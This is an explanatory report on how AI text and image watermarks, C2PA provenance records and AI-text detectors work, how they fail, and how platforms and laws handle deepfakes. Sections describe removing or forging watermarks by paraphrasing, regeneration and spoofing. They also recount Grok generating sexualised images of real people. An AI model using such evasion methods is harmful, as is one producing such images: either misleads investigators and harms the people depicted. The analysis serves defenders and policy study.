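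Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. That would take more than a billion candidates, but the software can calculate the effect of each round without drawing them. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the formula:

new probability = old probability × (1 + g − r)

Here g is the token's bit, and r is the total probability of all tokens whose bit is 1. Suppose "grey" and "overcast" each have a 50% chance, and only "grey" has a bit of 1. Then r is 0.5, so the probability of "grey" rises to 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% and that of "overcast" falls to 25%. If the preceding four words are different, the bits may be reversed, so neither word becomes more likely in the long run. If one word has a 99% chance and a bit of 0, and all the others have a bit of 1, its probability falls only to about 98%.

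To test a text, the detector averages the bits of its tokens. In unmarked text, each bit should be equally likely to be 0 or 1. A text of 200 tokens, with 30 rounds per token, has 6,000 bits, so the expected number of ones is 3,000, with a standard deviation of about 39. An average of 0.53 would mean 180 extra ones, or 4.6 standard deviations above the expected number, so a preference too slight for a reader to notice can still be strong evidence of a watermark.

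Later rounds add less evidence than early ones, because each round reduces the randomness left in the model's choice of words. Google also developed a detector that learns how to weigh the bits. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a competing watermark, reports that this detector performed much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text and needed retraining for each new setting.

Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to watermarked and unwatermarked answers. This result matters commercially because no company wants to sell worse answers than its rivals, but the trial didn't measure how well the watermark lasts after people edit the text. Dathathri and colleagues also acknowledge that a watermarked model's answers to the same question vary less, a small drawback that the ratings would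 not reveal.

### Claude's watermark and an attempt to check it

Since 2 August 2026, the EU has required AI providers that serve its market to mark generated content. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company chose a version of SynthID-Text and applies it worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the watermark to Europe. The watermark contains nothing about the customer, so an investigator can't use it to trace the person who requested the text.

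Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* currently lists 19 marked models. The watermark may be unreliable for six of the older ones if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

A watermark can show only that Claude was probably involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press office could put an AI mark on a human-drafted release by having Claude clean it up or translate it. This is more likely the more Claude changes. Correcting a few commas involves too few choices to hold a detectable mark, whereas in a translation Claude chooses every word. A school that punished every marked essay would therefore punish a student who wrote one in Spanish and asked Claude to translate it into English.

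Anthropic offers its text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, police, news media, researchers and schools, and to some business customers. Everyone else must rely on the company's statement that the watermark is there. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to check for it without the key by asking Claude Fable 5.1 to write a sentence containing a number and then choose one of four fruits. If the preceding tokens determine the watermark's bits, some numbers should consistently make the model favour one fruit.

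A published version of this test found no watermark in any of ten set-ups, although it worked on an open model that Desyatirikov had watermarked. One possible reason is that SynthID-Text stops marking when a run of words repeats. If Anthropic's software also includes the customer's question when checking for repeats, a test that supplies the number in the question turns off the watermark at the point it measures.

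Desyatirikov then redesigned the test so that Claude had to assemble the number itself. The probability that Fable would choose a particular fruit now varied by 0.57 depending on the number, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and refused some numbers more than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance. An open model with no watermark also showed a large variation, of 0.59. Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing any requests. A watermark is therefore the most likely explanation, but outsiders without the key can't yet reliably confirm or rule out a watermark.

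### Marks in pictures, video and sound

Google adds the watermark to pictures after the model has generated them. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks, an encoder that slightly changes the pixels and a decoder that looks for those changes. The method works with any image generator. The watermark can also hold a short message, such as which system made the picture. For audio, SynthID puts the watermark into the sound wave.

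A stronger watermark survives more editing but is more likely to be visible. Encoding a longer message makes the mark both harder to hide and less likely to survive editing. Google's engineers aimed for a mark that people can't see but that survives everyday changes such as cropping, compression, filters and screenshots (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining SynthID*).

Gowal and colleagues compared a version of Google's image watermark that is available to its partners with other watermarks applied to finished images. They set each detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, and Google's watermark did best at preserving image quality and surviving edits. Google was testing its own product, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The 0.1% false positive rate is also over 30 times the rate Kirchenbauer and colleagues chose for text.

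By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames with SynthID watermarks. A year later it reported 180 billion pieces of content, including material from partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that the service covers four companies and bars bulk queries. Romero (2026) reports in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* that Apple's models are due to join "soon". A clean result means only that the detector found no mark from a participating company, so the picture may be a real photograph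 or come from one of the many generators that don't use SynthID.

Opening the detector to everyone lets someone trying to remove a watermark check whether they have succeeded. Gowal and colleagues list a limit on the number of queries as one defence. The ban on bulk queries makes systematic trial and error harder, but someone with a single fake picture may need only a few attempts.

### Signed records of a file's history

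C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the main standard for provenance records. A camera, editing program or AI service that follows the standard writes statements about a file, such as which device or model made it and how it was edited. The tool combines these statements into a claim and signs the claim with a secret cryptographic key. C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls the package a manifest.

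The signature protects the record because the signed data includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes the picture without updating the record, the hash no longer matches. Anyone can check the signature with the signer's public key, but only the holder of the secret key can create it. A newspaper photograph might have one manifest from the camera, another from the program that cropped it and a third from the newspaper.

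Whether to believe a provenance record depends on who signed it. C2PA (2025) stresses that its credentials do not establish whether the statements in them are true. For example, a camera can correctly sign a photograph of a screen showing a fake. The record may also omit edits made in programs that don't update it.

The provenance record can be lost when someone converts the file to another format, saves it again or takes a screenshot. People often remove it by accident, and anyone can do so on purpose. Copied and pasted plain text has no file to hold a record, so Anthropic needs a watermark for text as well.

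Provenance records are most useful to honest people who want to prove where their material came from. A news agency can use one to show that its picture came from a particular camera on a particular day. A fraudster can remove the record, and since most files have never had one, its absence isn't suspicious.

A soft binding is one way to recover a lost record. The owner stores the record in a database, and software finds it again using a watermark in the picture or a content fingerprint, a code calculated from how the picture looks. Unlike a hash, this code should stay much the same after small edits. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) presents a benchmark of both methods for images, audio and video. A watermark is harder to lose than a signature but easier to forge, so it makes sense to use them together.

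### Detectors and innocent writers

Detectors work without help from the AI model's developer. Some are models trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the words are to a language model, because generated text tends to consist of likely words. Detectors may also pick up stylistic patterns such as the overuse of "quietly", which Anthropic gives as an example of AI style.

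The number of false accusations depends on how many texts really are AI-generated. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 1,000. The detector catches 90% of those, or 900, and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,000 honest ones, or 90. It has then flagged 990 essays, and

90 ÷ 990 ≈ 9%

of the accusations are false. With the same detector, this share changes sharply if cheating is more or less common:

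| AI-written essays among 10,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 52% |

A detector that is "99% accurate on human writing" can flag more honest essays than AI-written ones at a school where few students cheat. At the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used, a watermark test on 9,000 honest essays would produce 0.3 false flags on average, but it would miss every essay from a model that doesn't watermark its text.

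The actual false positive rate may be higher than 1%. Dathathri and colleagues note that detectors do badly on kinds of text they were not trained on, and may wrongly flag certain groups more often, such as people writing in a second language. Checking several essays by the same student doesn't solve this, because a style that triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again. A flag might justify asking a student about their drafts, but it is too weak to prove cheating.

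### How far apart human and machine writing are

Better engineering can improve a detector only up to a limit. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, calculated this limit from the total variation distance, or TV, between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if humans and machines write the same texts equally often, and 1 if they could never write the same text.

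A detector therefore can't catch a larger share of machine texts than its false positive rate plus TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector flags 1% of human texts, it can catch at most 21% of machine texts. TV must be at least 0.89 for a detector to catch 90% at that false positive rate, as the one in the university example did.

Averaging this limit over all possible false positive rates gives a bound on the AUROC. This common measure of accuracy is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1:

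AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With TV at 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, which is not much better than guessing.

The mathematics is sound for any two sources of text, but the assumption that the total variation distance between AI and human text shrinks as models improve is disputed. Sadasivan and colleagues supported it with artificial data and with four sizes of GPT-2, a 2019 model, after sorting all tokens into five groups to make the distance measurable. Larger models came closer to human text. But GPT-2 only learned to continue web pages, whereas developers train today's chatbots to answer in a particular style, which could move them further from the average human writer. People can also train or instruct a model to imitate a particular person, which may make the relevant distance small.

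Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that a small distance is a problem only for small samples. Suppose a habit appears in 60% of machine-written posts and 40% of human ones, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.2, and an investigator can learn little from one post. In 100 posts from the same account, however, the habit should appear about 60 times if a machine wrote them and about 40 times if a human did. An investigator who uses 50 as the cutoff would be wrong less than 3% of the time in either case.

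The number of samples needed for detection generally grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance, so halving the distance requires four times as many samples. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that detection is possible whenever the distance is above zero, given enough samples.

Their basic result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from one source. That is a reasonable approximation for a social media bot that has posted thousands of times. It fits a student's essay less well, because an essay is short and may mix the student's own sentences with a model's. The detector must also know what typical human and machine writing look like, and collecting more text from an unusual human writer doesn't make that person's writing more typical.

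The bound places little limit on watermark detection. The secret rule makes marked text statistically very different from human text, so the total variation distance between them can be close to 1 even if readers see no difference. Anyone who wants to avoid detection then has to remove the mark.

### Removing a watermark

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the output clearly worse. The attacker doesn't need the key, or even to know which watermark the developer used.

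The first assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed answer is as good as the original. The second is that they can make small random changes that often preserve quality and that, after enough steps, could lead to almost any other good answer. A watermark with few false positives can cover only a small share of the good answers to a question, because otherwise it would flag many human ones. An attacker who moves at random among good answers for long enough will therefore almost certainly reach one without the watermark.

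An attacker who rewrites a text to remove its watermark can change the meaning as long as the quality holds up. A student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade. Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of attack on three text watermarks, using a 7-billion-parameter model. The average detection score for the watermark by Kirchenbauer and colleagues fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to count as evidence of a watermark. When GPT-4 compared the texts before and after successful attacks, it judged the originals only slightly better.

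Zhang and colleagues expect the first assumption to become easier to satisfy as models get better at judging quality. The second is harder to check, since nobody can list all the good versions of a long report. It also fits some kinds of misuse better than others. A spammer can accept any persuasive message, but someone faking a photograph of a particular politician at a particular meeting needs the altered picture to still show that politician at that meeting.

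Less thorough methods can also evade detection. Sadasivan and colleagues used other models to paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens several times. At a 1% false positive rate, detection of the same watermark fell from 99.3% to 9.7%. Readers rated 77% of the paraphrased passages highly for preserving the content, so paraphrasing sometimes damaged the meaning. It also reduced the detection rate of an ordinary detector trained by OpenAI from 100% to 60%.

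Longer texts help the defender here too. Suppose rewriting reduces the share of green tokens from 65% to 55%. In 200 tokens, this gives

z = (110 − 100) ÷ √50 ≈ 1.4,

which is no evidence of a watermark. In 1,600 tokens, the same share gives z = (880 − 800) ÷ √400 = 4, enough to pass the threshold. A thorough rewrite may leave no excess of green tokens at all, and then length doesn't help.

Most people who misuse generated text won't go to this trouble. A student in a hurry pastes the answer, perhaps changing a few words, but Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing at least about a quarter of the tokens. Although Zhang and colleagues' proof rules out stopping determined attackers, they accept that weaker watermarks are still useful for making cheating and misinformation less convenient, tracing exact copies and keeping generated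 text out of training data.

AI editing, in which a model redraws part or all of a picture, can similarly weaken or remove image watermarks. *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026) cites several studies in which such editing made marks much harder to detect, and a proof that regeneration can remove invisible pixel-level marks. Someone who uses an AI tool to remove a stranger from a holiday photograph may therefore erase its watermark without meaning to. If the tool adds its own watermark, the picture will still carry a sign of AI processing, but it may no longer be traceable to the original generator.

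Laboratories test watermarks against different edits, so their results are hard to compare. *WARP* (2026) tests 32 image watermarking methods in the same 34 adversarial scenarios. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) focuses on whether watermarks survive published AI editing methods. Shared tests like these are a better guide to choosing a watermark than each developer's own figures, though a new editing tool can make any ranking out of date.

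### Forged marks

A false mark can do more harm than a missing one. Someone could put a watermark on a hateful text to make it look as if a company's model had written it, or mark a genuine photograph so that the person in it can dismiss it as AI-generated.

Sadasivan and colleagues showed that someone without the key can learn to imitate a text watermark by querying the model many times and studying which words it favours. They can then write text that the detector attributes to the model. This is harder if the watermark's bits depend on several preceding tokens, as in SynthID-Text, because there are far more combinations to learn.

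Because a watermark resists editing, an attacker can also exploit it without knowing the rule. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a fully marked text of 1,000 tokens would still score 6.3 after an attacker had changed 200 of them in the way that weakened the mark most. Someone could therefore insert a "not" or a false accusation into a model's harmless answer and leave the mark in place. The detector would correctly identify the model as the source of most of the words, but readers would also blame the model for the words the attacker added.

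*WARP* also tests overwriting, in which someone adds a second watermark to a picture to try to displace the first. If a picture carries two companies' marks, an investigator can't tell from the marks alone whether one is forged or whether someone edited one company's image with the other's tool.

Developers can make watermarks harder to forge by keeping the detector private, but then outsiders can't check the developers' claims. A signed C2PA record avoids this problem because checking a signature doesn't reveal how to make one. The record can still mislead if someone steals a signing key or persuades a trusted signer to sign a false statement. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible for watermarks and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

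A developer that stores its models' answers can also search them for a disputed text. If it finds only a harmless version, that is good evidence that somebody altered the text later. But storing customers' conversations raises privacy concerns, and the public has to trust the developer to report its findings honestly.

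## Finding and stopping misuse of AI-generated material in practice

A watermark or provenance record can help a victim only if the generator adds it, the platforms that carry the material preserve it and somebody checks it. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found frequent failures at all three steps, although some platforms have improved quickly. Most of the laws addressing the problem have taken effect since September 2025, so there is still little evidence of how well they work.

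### The path of a fake image

"Nudify" apps turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. They require no skill and often only one photo of the victim's face, according to *New Study Examines Features and Policies for 29 AI ‘Undressing’ Apps* (Bernard, 2025). They have also been easy to find. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies online harm, reports more than 600 identical adverts for nudify tools aimed at UK users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025. Apple and Google still had such apps in their stores in April 2026, despite their own rules, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). By June, ISD could no longer find them there with the same search terms.

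An investigator who gets hold of the image will want to know what made it. If the app runs an open-weight model, the image may have no watermark, because the app's operator can delete the code that adds one.

Someone then posts the image on a social network, often as a screenshot, which loses any signed provenance record. An ordinary upload can lose it too. In a Washington Post test described in the AI Incident Database, reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora generator on eight platforms. None of the platforms kept the provenance record, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of the video's origin.

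The platform may know little about the person who posted the image beyond an email address and an IP address, and both can be disposable. Anonymous accounts are also a problem in advertising. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, including some that used AI to impersonate public figures. The Commission provisionally finds that Meta did too little to detect fake accounts posting these adverts in bulk, and suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities. Advertisers are easier to verify than ordinary users because they have to pay, which leaves records.

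Even if investigators identify a website that hosts the image, its operator may be abroad. In June 2026 the US Justice Department seized the web addresses of sites that published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*. Losing an address inconveniences the operator, who can still put the same files up at a new one.

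Some blackmail victims pay for help they don't get. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) sued the company Digital Forensics for misleading people into believing that it would identify their blackmailers and end the blackmail. A federal court has temporarily halted the company's activities.

A cloned voice on the telephone is even harder to trace. Investigators have no file to examine unless the victim records the call, and that recording will have no provenance record from the generator. Even if the voice carries a watermark that survives the phone line, investigators must guess which company's detector to try.

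### Generators that leave no mark

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 popular image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, one from a harmless prompt and one from a prompt that obviously asked for a deepfake, which is synthetic or altered material that people could take for genuine. The deepfake prompt was usually for a photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the pictures for metadata, C2PA records and any watermark for which a public detector exists, and read the providers' documentation.

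Only 19 of the generators used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Nine added a visible label, but five of them let users remove it or leave it off, such as by ticking a box or buying a subscription.

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig found that developers often marked pictures made in their own products, but that the mark was missing when other people ran the same models. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own products marked the pictures, compared with two of ten systems on Hugging Face. Someone who wants an unmarked picture can therefore use a different website instead of defeating a watermark.

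Companies that mark their pictures often give investigators no way to check for the marks. In August 2026, after new laws had come into force, the publication Indicator and the human-rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 large providers. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

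### Labels on large platforms

Auditors can test platforms by posting AI-generated files and counting how many get a label. In Indicator's first such audit, in October 2025, five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts, or about a third. *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* reports that Google and Meta regularly failed to label material from their own generators.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues used ten generators to make 17 pictures and videos of a person walking down a street (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). They posted these from an empty account, and 24 hours later the platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads.

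| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | Not tested | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

The September numbers are small and the two tests used different mixes of generators, but Instagram's improvement is probably real. In September it labelled all five files from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the companies whose tools Indicator had used. If it had still been catching one such file in seven, the chance of five out of five would have been

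(1/7)⁵ = 1 ÷ 16,807.

Some of the failures occur because platforms do not check the metadata field that identifies a file as AI-generated. The press-photo standards body IPTC explains in *AI disclosure on social media* that Meta recorded the AI origin of its pictures in a field that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube were not checking. In September, Instagram, X and YouTube labelled none of the files they received from the Chinese generator Kling, although these contained a metadata field identifying them as AI-generated. Reading one more field takes little work compared with building a detector.

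When Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded their posts again, most of the metadata was gone. Google's and OpenAI's own tools could still recognise the same files as before, which suggests that the watermarks in the pixels had survived.

Newly generated files are the easiest case. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues also studied posts in ordinary circulation, collecting 10,722 public posts and examining 500 by hand. Among the 400 found by searching for risky subjects such as war, police and politicians, they identified 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true rate for posts like these could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 48%. Across all 500 posts, the deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

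The most convincing fakes may be missing from these figures. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only if they could see clear signs that it was AI-generated, and five posts in which they found no such signs had a platform's AI label. Viewers can miss the labels. On Instagram, only 60% of the AI labels appeared directly on the post, and people had to open the description to see the rest.

### What the rules require

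Four sets of rules now cover different parts of the path from generator to viewer:

| Rule | Who must act | What triggers the duty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generators; organisations and professionals who use them | Generating material; publishing a deepfake or AI text on a matter of public interest | Mainly national authorities |
| China's labelling measures | Generators, platforms, app stores and people who post | Generating or sharing AI material | The Cyberspace Administration and other state bodies |
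| California AI Transparency Act | Generators with over a million monthly users; large platforms and model-hosting sites from 2027; camera makers from 2028 | Generating or distributing pictures, video or sound | State and local authorities |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images; platforms that host users' material | Publishing without consent; a valid removal request | Federal prosecutors; the FTC for platforms |

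Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). On 10 June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* notes that signatories can rely on the code as evidence of compliance. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) puts the number of signatories at roughly 190. Indicator found that only 82 had signed the section on providing detectors, so the paper overstates the commitment when it describes all signatories as committed to providing them.

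Article 50 also has gaps at the same points where the fake nude got through. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig explain that it covers finished systems, not the models inside them, so a developer who only publishes weights doesn't have to mark anything. Of the 40 generators they found through search engines and an app store, only three had a provider based in the EU. People acting in a purely personal capacity, as many do on social media, don't have to disclose deepfakes.

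The Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate EU law, fills part of the gap. It requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create. It suggests prominent labels on deepfakes as one measure but does not require them. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

China's measures, in force since 1 September 2025, come closest to covering the whole path from generation to posting. Providers of AI generators must add hidden metadata, and a visible label where the material could mislead people. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell viewers whether a post is AI-generated or only suspected to be. People who post AI material must declare it, and nobody may remove or forge the labels. A provider can supply a file without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility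 for it, but must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

California's act applies to pictures, video and sound, but not to text, as the National Law Review points out. Since 2 August 2026, large generators have had to embed hidden provenance data, offer users a visible label and provide a free detector. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the act gives private individuals no right to sue, so victims must rely on public authorities to enforce it. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data and show it to users, and must not knowingly remove it. Sites that offer models for download will also have to stop knowingly distributing generators that don't comply. The act is the only one of the four sets of rules aimed directly at the open-weight gap, though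 it can't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a victim doesn't have to show where an image came from. The act covers both real intimate images and realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies they know of, according to the FTC (2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation. If a platform misses the deadline, the victim can report it through a government website (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 nudify companies that appeared to have no way for victims to request removal.

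The word "identical" is the weak point, because cropping the picture or changing its colours makes a new file, and the victim may have to find it and send another request. Platforms could catch many of these copies with content fingerprints that tolerate small edits. In September 2026, Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), told technology companies they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

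### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would alter photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the victims included celebrities, politicians and, reportedly, children. Grok's developer, xAI, was closely tied to X, and Grok posted many of the pictures publicly in reply to users' requests.

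The legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that users used Grok to generate and spread at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, based on a sample of Grok's pictures, so "at least" is too strong, but even a much lower number would be very serious.

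The fastest official response came from Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked the service around 10 January and restored access within weeks, after receiving assurances from the company. Ofcom opened an investigation in the same week as the blocks. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X restricted the editing of pictures of real people in mid-January, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the DSA on 26 January.

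The investigations have been much slower than the blocks. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its investigation in mid-October, and the Commission had not reached a decision in its own when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that Grok was still hosting sexualised fakes of famous women in June.

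Better watermarks would have made little difference here, because everybody knew which model had made the pictures. The failure came earlier, when the company released a tool that would make them. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA mentioned Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

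Some of the newer rules were not yet in force. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal deadline took effect in May, and an EU ban on AI nudification tools only at the start of December. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs more rules when it has not enforced those it has. But a ban may be easier to enforce than the DSA's general duty to manage risks, because a regulator can test in an afternoon whether a tool digitally undresses people, while a dispute with X over whether its risk assessment should have covered Grok could last months.

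### Labels and misplaced trust

If people get used to seeing labels on AI-generated pictures, they may assume that a picture without one is real. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues cite studies in which labelling made people more likely to believe misleading AI material that had no label. Labels can also make people doubt true claims that come with an AI-generated illustration.

Their own sample shows how little a missing label proves. Deepfakes made up 43 of the 400 posts on risky subjects, or 11%. Setting aside the 14 that had labels leaves

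29 ÷ 386 ≈ 7.5%.

A viewer who trusted every unlabelled post would still be wrong about one in 13 of them. Defenders of labels cite other studies which found that labels help people recognise AI material and resist misinformation. They also argue that the false reassurance should shrink as platforms label more AI material. That seems right for material from the large generators, but a careful deceiver will choose a generator that leaves no mark, however good platforms become at labelling. Platforms could reduce the harm by telling users plainly that an unlabelled picture may also be synthetic.

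Wrong labels can also hurt people, such as a photographer whose genuine picture is labeled AI-generated. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of 40 platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let people appeal labels. YouTube has since begun to let creators remove labels that its detector applied, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

### Privacy and anonymous speech

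A provenance record can expose people without naming them. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that the second draft of the EU's code encouraged companies to record which system made a file and when. From these details, the company may be able to find the customer's account in its logs. That could help the colleague in the fake nude, but a government could use the same method to find someone who made a satirical picture of its leader. The risk is greatest in China, where users generally register under their real names and companies must keep records of who received files without visible labels.

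Some platforms strip metadata partly for privacy, since it can include where and when someone took a photograph. California's act separates data about the system that made a file from data about the person who used it, and the public detectors it requires may show only the data about the system. A platform could similarly delete the location and keep the AI mark. If the police need the customer's name, they can ask a court to order the company to provide it, so how well this protects anonymous speech depends on the country's courts.

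Laws against the tools raise another free-speech problem. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) condemns nudify apps and Grok's pictures but thinks the law is far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. A law against publishing intimate images without consent is easier to defend, but it can help only after someone has made the image.

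### False removal requests

A 48-hour deadline gives platforms a reason to remove first and ask questions later. Suppose a moderator thinks there is only a 10% chance that a complaint is genuine. At the maximum penalty, the expected cost of leaving the image up is

0.10 × $53,088 ≈ $5,309.

A platform risks almost nothing by removing reported material, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A politician could use a false complaint to get rid of an embarrassing but genuine photograph, and the act gives the person who posted it no right to have it restored.

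The act requires some effort from the person complaining. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*, one company's version of the form, requires a signature, the location of the image, contact details and a good-faith statement that the person depicted did not consent. US copyright law also lets people demand removal, but it requires them to swear to part of their claim under penalty of perjury and gives the other side a way to reply.

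Supporters of the deadline argue that wrongly leaving an image up does more harm than wrongly removing one. A platform can restore a lawful picture later, but a victim can't recover copies that thousands of people downloaded while a moderator was deciding. The act also covers only intimate images, so most political speech is outside it. Congress could keep the 48-hour deadline and add a penalty for knowingly false requests and a right of appeal after removal, without making genuine victims wait longer.
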